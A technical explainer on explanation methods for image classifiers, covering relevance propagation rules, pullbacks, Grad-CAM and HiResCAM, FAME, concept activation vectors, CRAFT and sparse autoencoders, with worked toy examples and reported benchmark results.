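Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) call this rule LRP-z in *When Explanations Lie*. In a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, it gives the same map as gradient times input.

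A second rule, z⁺, divides the relevance in proportion to the positive contributions only. Snow gets 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, fur gets 0.75 and blue eyes get nothing. A third rule calculates shares separately for the positive and negative contributions, multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, and subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, snow gets 4.5, fur 1.5 and blue eyes −3. All three rules conserve the total of 3, so conservation, like completeness in Integrated Gradients, doesn't determine which division is right.

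Excitation backprop (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*) uses the z⁺ rule but interprets it as a random walk. The walk starts at an output unit and moves down one layer at a time. At each step, the probability of moving to an input is proportional to its activation times its weight, and is zero if the weight is negative. From the "wolf" unit, the walk goes to snow with probability 0.75 and to fur with probability 0.25. The map shows the probability of visiting each position, summed over the channels of a chosen layer.

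Zhang and colleagues used the method on a classifier they had trained to assign about 18,000 tags to web images. In a photograph of a family, the map for "father" fell mostly on the child. They inferred that the classifier's "father" score may depend strongly on a child being present. Removing the child from the photograph would test this.

In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, however, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues added an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, whose weights were the elephant unit's with their signs reversed, and subtracted its map from the elephant's. The resulting "contrastive" map picked out the elephant more clearly. In the wolf example, the reversed unit sends the whole walk to blue eyes, so the signal that continues downwards after the subtraction is 0.75 for snow, 0.25 for fur and −1 for blue eyes.

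### Why the later layers lose their influence

The zebra example points to a general weakness of the z⁺ rule. Suppose that each layer has two units, and each unit passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25% to that unit's neighbour. The "wolf" score starts entirely on the left unit and the "husky" score entirely on the right. One layer down, the left/right splits are 75/25 and 25/75. After five layers they are about 52/48 and 48/52, and after ten they differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The relevance is then distributed almost identically for both classes, although the last layer started them on different units.

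Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Each layer of the z⁺ rule multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Each multiplication mixes vectors that also have no negative entries, so the possible results form an ever narrower cone. Apart from certain exceptions, such as matrices with columns at right angles to each other, the product of a long enough chain of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector. Since a map is normalised before display, the last layer can then change at most the map's sign.

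Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions mix the signal more slowly than fully connected layers do. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence on VGG16, ResNet50 and a small network, using 200 images. On VGG16, the z⁺ rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. They also replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with random vectors and checked whether the resulting signals in earlier layers pointed in the same direction. In this test, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps noisy.

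True gradients avoid the problem because their matrices contain both positive and negative weights. The same is true of gradient times input, and therefore of LRP-z. Black-box methods avoid it because they do not use a backward chain. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It sends back differences between the image's activations and those of a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

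The same reasoning explains why contrastive maps help. In the 75/25 example, subtracting the "husky" map from the "wolf" map after five layers removes the part they share and leaves about 0.03 on the left and −0.03 on the right. Rescaling makes this small difference visible, but the difference shrinks further with more layers.

Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it applies a ReLU to the signal, so it is no longer a chain of matrix multiplications. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one theory for both cases. It drops the assumption of non-negative matrices and explains the insensitivity by showing how the map gradually aligns with the input from layer to layer. It also cites the finding that many of these methods do well when researchers cover the highlighted regions and measure the effect on the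 score. The two results are compatible because a map that outlines the main object will often mark pixels that matter, even if it would mark the same ones for any class.

### The network as a linear map that depends on the image

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the gradient for a different reason. They argue that it is the wrong generalisation of the weights in a linear classifier. For any one image, each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix. A ReLU layer multiplies each value by 1 or 0, and an attention layer mixes tokens in proportions computed from the image. Multiplying all these matrices together gives one matrix for the whole network, so that

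f(x) = W(x)x

An extra input fixed at 1 takes care of the biases. To explain a class, one chooses a vector u that has a 1 for that class and 0 for all others. The pullback is

ν(x) = W(x)ᵀu

and the class score equals the sum of each pixel multiplied by its entry in ν(x), plus a bias term. For the snowy photograph in the two-input "wolf" network, y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), the pullback is (6, −3), and the score is 6 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.4 − 1.5 = 2.7.

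Here the pullback equals the gradient, because small changes to the image switch no gates and so leave W(x) constant. The same is true of any network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, except exactly where a gate switches.

Many transformers instead use a smooth activation called GELU, which computes z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ(z) acts as a gate that opens gradually. The pullback multiplies the signal by Φ(z), whereas the gradient multiplies it by Φ(z) + zΦ′(z), because Φ(z) also changes with z. The two factors can have opposite signs. At z = −1, the pullback's factor is 0.16 and the gradient's is −0.08.

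Attention has the same complication, because its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, and changing the image changes both the values and the weights. The gradient includes both effects, whereas the pullback keeps the weights fixed and includes only the change in the values. The pullback also ignores how the image affects the averages used in normalisation layers. It therefore describes how the current output is composed, but it can miss why the network attended to the snow.

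The equation f(x) = W(x)x also allows more than one choice of W(x). For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the rows (x₂, 0) and (0, x₁) both give the right output, but they assign it to different inputs. Satkiewicz and colleagues choose W(x) by following the structure of each layer, which is natural but not required by the equation.

### Soft gates

For ReLU networks, the pullback alone would reproduce the noisy gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the noise to gates that switch abruptly, and they replace the hard gate with a soft one in the backward pass only:

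hard gate: 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0
soft gate: Φ(z/τ), with temperature τ = 0.6

Here z is the pre-activation, the value that enters the ReLU. For two units with pre-activations of −0.1 and +0.1, the hard gate gives 0 and 1, while the soft gate gives the much closer values Φ(−0.17) = 0.43 and Φ(0.17) = 0.57.

If small variations of the image make the pre-activation vary normally around z with standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the fraction of variations for which the gate is open. SmoothGrad estimates a similar average by running many noisy copies of the image, while the soft gate needs only one backward pass. The soft gate gives the exact average for a single gate, but combining gates this way assumes that they vary independently, which is probably false for units that respond to the same patch of snow.

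The backward rule for max pooling changes in a similar way. For activations of 1.0 and 0.9, the usual rule sends the whole signal to the first, while a softmax with a temperature of 0.3 sends 58% to the first and 42% to the second.

In the "wolf" network, dark ground with x₁ = 0.3 gave a pre-activation of −0.3 and a gradient of (0, 0). The soft gate is Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, so the soft pullback is about (1.85, −0.93). It correctly indicates that brighter ground could lead to a "wolf" score, but the unit contributes nothing to the present score, which is 0. The soft pullback therefore describes what the network responds to near the image, but it lacks the exact link to the score, which was the justification for the pullback.

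At a very high temperature τ, every ReLU gate approaches 0.5 regardless of the image, and with the pooling softened in the same way, the map would hardly depend on the image. Lowering τ too far brings back the noise. On ResNet50, a temperature of 0.3 raised infidelity, the measure that Satkiewicz and colleagues emphasise most, from 6.0 to 25.5 (lower is better). Positive gates alone do not cause the collapse that Sixt and colleagues found, because the soft pullback still multiplies by the network's signed weights.

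### PullbackAscent

Softening works less well for attention and normalisation, where the assumption of independence is harder to defend. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore also follow the pullback for several steps, in a procedure called PullbackAscent:

1. Compute the soft pullback for the chosen class at the present image.
2. Scale it to length 1, multiply it by a step size of 20 and add it to the image.
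3. Repeat, usually for five steps in all.

The explanation is the final image minus the original. In the "wolf" network, the gradient is zero at the dark-ground image with coat brightness 0.4, so ordinary gradient ascent leaves the image unchanged. The soft pullback points towards brighter ground and a darker coat. Two steps of length 0.1 change the inputs from (0.3, 0.4) to about (0.48, 0.31), which opens the gate and raises the score from 0 to 0.44.

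If the chosen class is the one the network already predicts, the procedure strengthens that class's features in the photograph. If it is another class, the procedure changes existing shapes to look more like that class. In examples from Satkiewicz and colleagues, PullbackAscent draws sharp, recognisable structures while gradient ascent mostly adds noise, even though neither uses an image generator to keep the result realistic. The examples are striking, but the fact that people recognise the structures is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

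### How the pullbacks performed

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their maps on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet50, VGG11 and a vision transformer called PVT. They compared four gradient methods (the plain map, the ascent, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad) with versions that used soft pullbacks instead. FusionGrad averages over noisy copies of both the image and the network's weights. Across five main measures and three networks, pullbacks were better in 46 of the 60 comparisons, worse in seven and not clearly different in seven.

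| Measure | Better | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (error in predicting the effect of changed patches) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus (attribution on the correct image in a mosaic) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Max sensitivity (change in the map after a tiny change to the image) | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The largest gains were in infidelity. On ResNet50, mean infidelity fell from 29.5 for gradient ascent to 5.4 for PullbackAscent. Most of the improvement on that network came from the soft gates, since a single soft pullback scored 6.0, against 83.3 for the plain gradient. The repeated steps mattered more on PVT, where the score fell from 6.3 after one pullback to 1.6 after five steps. The infidelity test changes whole patches, so the result suggests that pullbacks predict the effect of changes like replacing snow with grass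 better than gradients do.

Pullbacks did less well on the two correlation measures, which compare the amount of attribution in parts of the image with the effect of altering those parts. On monotonicity correlation, pullbacks lost as many comparisons as they won, and SmoothGrad had the best mean of all methods on VGG11 and PVT. The overall advantage of pullbacks was also less consistent for the transformer (13 of 20 comparisons) than for the two convolutional networks (33 of 40). Satkiewicz and colleagues did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons, though the infidelity differences are too large for that to matter much.

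PullbackAscent also did poorly on the random-logit check, which correlates the map for the true class with the map for a random other class, so lower is better. On ResNet50 the correlation was 0.212, against 0.002 for gradient ascent, and the other networks showed the same pattern. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the ascent reuses features that several classes share, such as an outline that it can turn into either of two animals. A higher correlation would then partly reflect shared structure in the image instead of a map that ignores the class. They support this explanation with example pictures but don't test it separately. A correlation of 0.212 is still far below that of the near-identical maps that the z⁺ rule produced.

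Average correlations on this check can be misleading because positive and negative values cancel. For a single soft pullback on ResNet50, the mean correlation was only 0.062 but the standard deviation was 0.42, so many pairs of maps must have been strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

The method is fast. On a laptop, processing ten images with ResNet50 took 0.10 seconds for a soft pullback, 0.42 seconds for PullbackAscent, 2.6 seconds for SmoothGrad and 9.4 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

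### Other uses of the effective linear map

The design of B-cos networks encourages the effective weights W(x) to align with the image, so that the weights themselves form a readable picture. A later technique, B-cosification, converts an existing network by changing its architecture and training it further. The picture then explains the converted network, which may not make exactly the same decisions as the original. DAVE (2026), by Wróbel and colleagues, works on vision transformers. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe it as essentially refining the ordinary pullback by averaging it over small changes to the image and over spatial transformations.

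### The claim of a hidden linear model

An early version of the pullback work included a much stronger claim. In *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Satkiewicz (2025) presented pullbacks as evidence that deep networks may contain an implicit linear model. The paper's abstract at the time read that ReLU networks "learn an implicit linear model we can actually tap into".

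One commenter objected that deep networks are not linear and that linear models cannot do what makes these networks useful. Another replied that a network is only locally linear and that much of what is interesting about it is nonlinear. Readers also questioned whether the pictures were good evidence, since earlier saliency methods had produced convincing images that turned out to be illusions.

Satkiewicz answered that "linear" referred to a feature space, as in a kernel machine, which transforms the input by a fixed rule and then takes a weighted sum. In a ReLU network, each path from a pixel to the score would be a feature. Its value is the pixel multiplied by the gates along the path, and its weight is the product of the network's weights along the path. If training changed only the weights and left the gates alone, the network would be linear in these features. In the discussion under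 *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, Satkiewicz claimed that real networks approximate such a machine during training. As for the pictures, Satkiewicz replied that five plain steps of ascent already brought out the features a person would choose.

The reply clears up the misunderstanding about linearity, but neither it nor agreement with a person's choice of features shows that the gates behave this way. The revised paper no longer bases its argument on a hidden linear model. It starts from the equation f(x) = W(x)x, which allows the matrix to change with every image, and argues for soft pullbacks mainly from their measured performance. The kernel machine remains in an appendix as a hypothesis that the most active paths become mostly fixed early in training, which Satkiewicz and colleagues leave for future work to investigate systematically.

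## Gradients at hidden layers: class activation maps and concept directions

A backward pass that stops at a hidden layer, before it reaches the pixels, gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation in that layer. These activations carry more meaning than single pixels. For example, a channel in a late layer may respond to fur or eyes, and its feature map shows where they appear. The gradient has also passed through fewer gates, so it is usually less noisy. But the map is much coarser, and someone still has to work out what each channel represents.

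### From feature maps to a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, backpropagate the gradient only as far as the last convolutional layer, because its units respond to parts of objects and its feature maps keep the spatial layout that the fully connected layers discard. They found that heatmaps computed from earlier layers distinguished less well between classes.

Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and let y be the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per channel:

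αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over i, j of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU:

L = ReLU(sum over k of αₖAᵏ)

The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between its cells. In VGG16 the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each covers 16 × 16 pixels.

Suppose the class is "wolf". A snow channel has the feature map [[4,0],[0,0]] and a weight of 0.5, and a blue-eyes channel has the feature map [[0,0],[0,2]] and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is [[2,0],[0,−2]]. The ReLU turns this into [[2,0],[0,0]], which removes the evidence against "wolf". Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes marked other objects as well. To show the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients, which here gives [[0,0],[0,2]] after the ReLU.

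Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method called class activation mapping, or CAM. CAM needs a network that averages each feature map to a single number (global average pooling) and computes the score as a weighted sum of these averages. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so, leaving out the bias,

y = sum over k of wₖ × (average of Aᵏ) = average over i, j of (sum over k of wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

The expression in the last brackets is the CAM map, and its average is the score. In such a network, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so the two channels in the example would have wₖ = 2 and wₖ = −4. The score would be 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, but the Grad-CAM map still has a bright cell because the ReLU has removed the evidence that cancels it.

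VGG16 does not have this structure, so using CAM requires replacing its fully connected layers and retraining it, which raised its classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original network and located objects about as well, with a localisation error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for pixel gradients. Its maps also agreed better with occlusion maps than those from guided backpropagation did, but both rank correlations were low, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

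Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Since guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph, the stripes and whiskers in the product may reflect what is in the image rather than what determined the decision.

The Grad-CAM paper's most useful example is a classifier that distinguishes doctors from nurses, trained on 250 pictures per class from an image search. Its test accuracy was 82%, and Grad-CAM marked faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining with more female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the size of each class the same, gave 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps only marked regions of the picture, so the conclusion that the network relied on gender also drew on its mistakes, such as labelling female doctors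 as nurses, and on the make-up of the training set.

A class with a low score can still have a clear map, because programs usually rescale the map to a fixed range. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of the dog's class fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for that class still marked the dog. They count this as robustness, but the map also did not reveal that the prediction had changed.

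### The cost of averaging the gradient

Averaging the gradients over a feature map loses no information under global average pooling, because the gradient is the same at every position. In other networks, averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. Suppose a single channel has activations [[1,4],[0,0]] and gradients [[3,0],[0,1]]. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns [[1,4],[0,0]]. This map is brightest at the top right, where the gradient is 0 and a small change in the activation would have no effect on the score.

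Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

Hᵢⱼ = sum over k of Aᵏᵢⱼ × ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

In the example, this gives [[3,0],[0,0]].

The proof behind HiResCAM applies to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The score is then

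y = b + sum over k, i, j of wᵏᵢⱼAᵏᵢⱼ

The derivative with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ is wᵏᵢⱼ, so Hᵢⱼ is exactly what position (i, j) adds to the score, and the map sums to y − b. HiResCAM is gradient times input at a hidden layer. It is exact here because everything after that layer is linear, so no ReLU can switch on or off and no unit can saturate. VGG16 has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so HiResCAM is not guaranteed to be exact for it. ResNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling, and for them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to a constant factor.

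Draelos and Carin compared the methods on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, using a ResNet and a DenseNet with the pooling removed. HiResCAM's distance from the "locations used" was zero because the proof defines those locations as the HiResCAM map, so the comparison only measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly more with the outlines of objects (31.8% against 29.1%), and for most classes online workers judged its maps larger, smoother and more focused on the object. People might therefore prefer the less faithful map. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had predicted lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

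### Returning to the pixels

The HiResCAM proof applies to cells of the last feature map, not to pixels. In a 7 × 7 map of a photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, each cell lies over a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much larger area because of the repeated convolutions. When we enlarge the map to fit the photograph, we assume that the evidence lies directly under the cell.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this assumption by changing a photograph until the activations in one cell approached zero, then checking which pixels had changed. Each step is

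x ← x − (1/255) × g / (largest absolute value in g)

where g is the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the sum of the absolute activations in that cell. After 500 steps, the size of the change at each pixel forms the map, which they convert to grey and blur. In ResNet101, some cells depended mainly on a small area, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In deeper face-recognition networks, cells in the top row drew on the centre of the face. These are individual examples, so they establish that an enlarged map can be misplaced but not how often.

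To explain a class, FAME lowers the class score instead of a cell's activations. Zhang and Günther tested it on five ImageNet photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. In the table below, overlap measures how well each map matches the box around the object, and the removal scores measure how much deleting the highest-ranked pixels worsens the prediction. Higher values are better throughout. FullGradCAM combines gradients from the input and all the feature maps.

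| Method | Overlap | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| HiResCAM | 38.8% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |
| FAME | 46.1% | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |

FAME is clearly best at finding the most influential tenth of the pixels, but it comes last when half of all pixels are removed. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have the same scores, as expected for networks with global average pooling.

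FAME grew out of a method for making adversarial images, which fool a network with small changes. Its map therefore shows which pixels to change to lower the score, and these need not be the pixels that produced the score. FAME also takes 500 backward passes with the default settings, whereas Grad-CAM takes one partial pass. The blur removes some of the resolution that FAME gains.

### A direction for a named concept

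None of these maps can tell whether the network responded to the whiteness of the snow or to its texture. Kim and colleagues test for a property that the user names, such as "striped", by turning it into a direction in activation space:

1. Collect images that show the property, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
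4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped group, and scale it to length 1.

The result, v, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Let f(x) be the activations for image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which computes the "zebra" score from them. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the dot product

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

If v = (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score by about the length of the step.

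Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

The TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so if four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 1, 0.3, 0.01 and −2, the score is 0.75. Their average is −0.17, which could support the conclusion that stripes count slightly against "zebra".

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both sets are random, and a single vector can get a high score by chance. If only a linear layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 or 1 for almost any direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random images. They then use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect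 for a meaningless concept. In the zebra class, "dotted" had a high score but failed the test. A concept that passes has a consistent relation to the class, but its label may still be wrong.

The method linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras in two Google networks. It also linked "female" to aprons, although neither network had been trained with gender labels. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for the "dumbbell" class.

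Kim and colleagues also checked the scores against an approximate ground truth. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. People who had only pixel attribution maps picked the more important cue 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

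### What the example images put into the vector

A CAV encodes whatever distinguishes the two sets of images, including features the user did not intend. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest pictures showed pinstripes, which suggests that the "CEO" vector encoded suits or ties.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls concept vectors entangled when the vector for one concept also separates images with and without another. Suppose a layer has two units, one for stripes and one for grass, and most of the striped examples are zebras on grass. The vector for "striped" might then be (0.9, 0.44). If the class depends only on grass, with a gradient of (0, 3), the sensitivity to "striped" is still 1.32. The TCAV score would be 1, even though the classifier does not use stripes.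 In a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found that entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret, and that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a vector meant.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples. It normally has a separate entry for every channel at every position, so if the stripes are always on the left, the vector can come to represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues use this to test whether the class is equally sensitive to the concept at different positions, by training a separate vector for each.

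Vectors from different layers can also be inconsistent. Two vectors are consistent if adding one in an early layer always has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. ReLUs can make this impossible. For example, if the next layer computes max(0, a − 1), adding 1 to a changes the result by 0 when a = 0 and by 1 when a = 3, so no fixed addition in the later layer matches both. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting each vector by position.

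### Separable, encoded and used

A linear classifier may fail to find a concept that the network encodes. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose its last hidden layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Four linear class scores can tell the animals apart. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from lions and cows.

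Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the line with a curved boundary, which can enclose several clusters, and report the fraction of a class that falls in the "striped" region. This detects more ways of encoding a concept, but the fraction doesn't use the gradient of the class score. If every zebra falls in the region, the network distinguishes striped animals, but its "zebra" score may still depend on something other than stripes.

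A network may encode a concept without using it. For example, if the concept direction v = (1, 0) perfectly separates striped images from others but the class gradient is (0, 1), the sensitivity to stripes is zero. A positive TCAV score also does not show that a particular photograph contains the concept or that the concept produced the prediction.

### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of. The method in *CRAFT* instead derives them from the network's activations. It takes images that the network assigns to one class, whether correctly or not, and cuts them into crops. The activations of n crops form a table A, which it approximates as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

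A ≈ UWᵀ

The columns of W are the concept directions, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. For example, a crop with activations (2, 3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) contains two parts of the first concept and one of the second. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer.

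CRAFT ranks concepts by their total Sobol indices instead of by gradients, which can be noisy. It multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1. A concept's index is the share of the resulting variation in the class score that depends on that concept, including through its interactions with others. If the score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. When the researchers deleted or restored concepts in order of importance, this ranking predicted the changes in the score better than TCAV's. To locate a concept in an image, CRAFT differentiates through the factorisation and applies an ordinary attribution method to the concept's amount.

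In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of a man on the moon as a "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap could not explain why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". People in ImageNet's shovel photographs often wear ski pants because they are clearing snow, and the legs of the spacesuit apparently resembled them. This explanation is convincing, but people named both concepts after looking at image crops, and the "ski pants" direction might respond to any thick, pale fabric. Changing the legs of the suit in the photograph would test the explanation.

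CRAFT also helped people predict how a biased classifier of huskies and wolves would label new images. By the last of three sessions, people using CRAFT were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those using Grad-CAM and 62.9% for those without explanations. In a harder task with two species of fox, people using CRAFT were right only 49.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% for those without explanations.

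Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, reverse the order by weighting the activations by their attribution to the class before factorising them, so that activations with no role in the decision do not become concepts. To test the concepts, they found a crop for each of a class's four concepts, excluding crops that the network already assigned to that class, and stacked the crops into one picture. A ResNet50 predicted the intended class from this picture for 911 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For "basketball", a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor were enough for a confidence of 0.87.

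The test shows that the crops together are sufficient for the prediction, but not which of their properties matter. It also exposes failures, such as when the network classified the picture for "Alaskan malamute" as "Siberian husky" because the two breeds have nearly the same concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that favoured one breed from those that favoured the other, and used it for the weighting. With the new concepts, the network predicted "Alaskan malamute" with a confidence of 0.81.

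Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used for the woodpecker, traces relevance through one channel at a time. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation from the class score to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. If the snow channel has a relevance of 3 and the blue-eye channel −1, the snow map distributes only the 3 across the pixels. The maps for all channels in the layer add up to the ordinary relevance map.

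Choosing a channel's example images by relevance rather than activation can give different images, because a channel might respond strongly to white walls but contribute to the "wolf" score only when it responds to snow. The maps still depend on the propagation rule. With the z⁺ rule, maps for different channels could become almost identical at the pixel level, for the reason Sixt and colleagues found.

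### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, especially in vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each set of activations from only a few. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses this version:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b)),  â = W_dec z + b

Here a is the list of activations for one image patch, and TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make â as close as possible to a. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained.

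To rank the features for a class, they multiply a gradient by an activation:

importance of feature i = ∂m/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − median of zᵢ)

where m is the class score minus the average score of all classes. By the chain rule, ∂m/∂zᵢ is the dot product of the gradient of m with the feature's direction. This is the same calculation as in TCAV, with a direction that the autoencoder learned instead of one that a user defined. The second factor measures how much more of the feature the image contains than usual. With a gradient of 0.5, an activation of 6 and a median of 0, the importance is 3, which estimates how much the score would fall if the feature returned to its median.

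The researchers select features layer by layer, working backwards from the class score and ranking each feature by its effect on those already chosen. They then keep the selected features, set the rest to their medians and measure how much of the class score remains. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the average over different numbers of features was 74.2% for an ordinary vision transformer, and 94.1% after a correction for noisy gradients. Keeping the network's own units instead preserved only 61.4%, with the same correction. The features therefore describe what the score depends on more compactly than the units do, whether or not a person can name them.

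### Joining a concept to its place and contribution

A concept score covers a whole class, while a heatmap covers one photograph but has no names on it. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, combine the two. They compute a concept vector by subtracting the average activations of random images from those of the concept images. They then average it over all positions, which leaves one number pₖ per channel and removes its dependence on place. The concept map is

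M = ReLU(sum over k of pₖAᵏ)

This is the Grad-CAM formula with pₖ in place of the averaged gradient, so the map shows where the network detects the concept, whatever the class. To measure its contribution, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps, with maps of zeros as the baseline. The concept's attribution to a class is

sum over i, j of Mᵢⱼ × (sum over k of pₖ × IGᵏᵢⱼ)

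after they rescale M, p and the attributions and remove negative values. An activation thus counts only if it belongs to a channel linked to the concept, lies where the concept appears and raises the class score.

In one photograph, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. Attributions of overlapping concepts do not sum to the total score, so another concept could also account for more than half.

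To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They then measured how much each network relied on the letters by testing it on images with wrong tags. The attributions followed the resulting loss of accuracy, whereas the TCAV scores for the animals and objects hardly changed across the first four networks. In the network trained only on tagged images, the "Z" tag received almost no attribution because the network predicted "zebra" whenever the other two tags were missing.

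Visual-TCAV has the practical drawback that a user must choose each concept and collect images of it. For networks with more than two classes, it also leaves out concepts that lower a class's score. Its explanation of "wolf" would therefore omit the blue eyes, as Grad-CAM's did.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. It uses the language model GPT-4o to generate attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to mark them in the photographs. It keeps attributes that occur in at least 15% of a class's images and meet a threshold for how much of the object they cover, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It builds each concept vector from 100 marked segments of the concept and 100 of other concepts, and masks the segments' surroundings at every layer to reduce the background's influence.

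For each concept, ConEx multiplies a concept map like Visual-TCAV's by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the matching channels. It then blanks out the concept's region in the photograph and records the relative drop in the class probability:

weight = (p − p without the concept) / p

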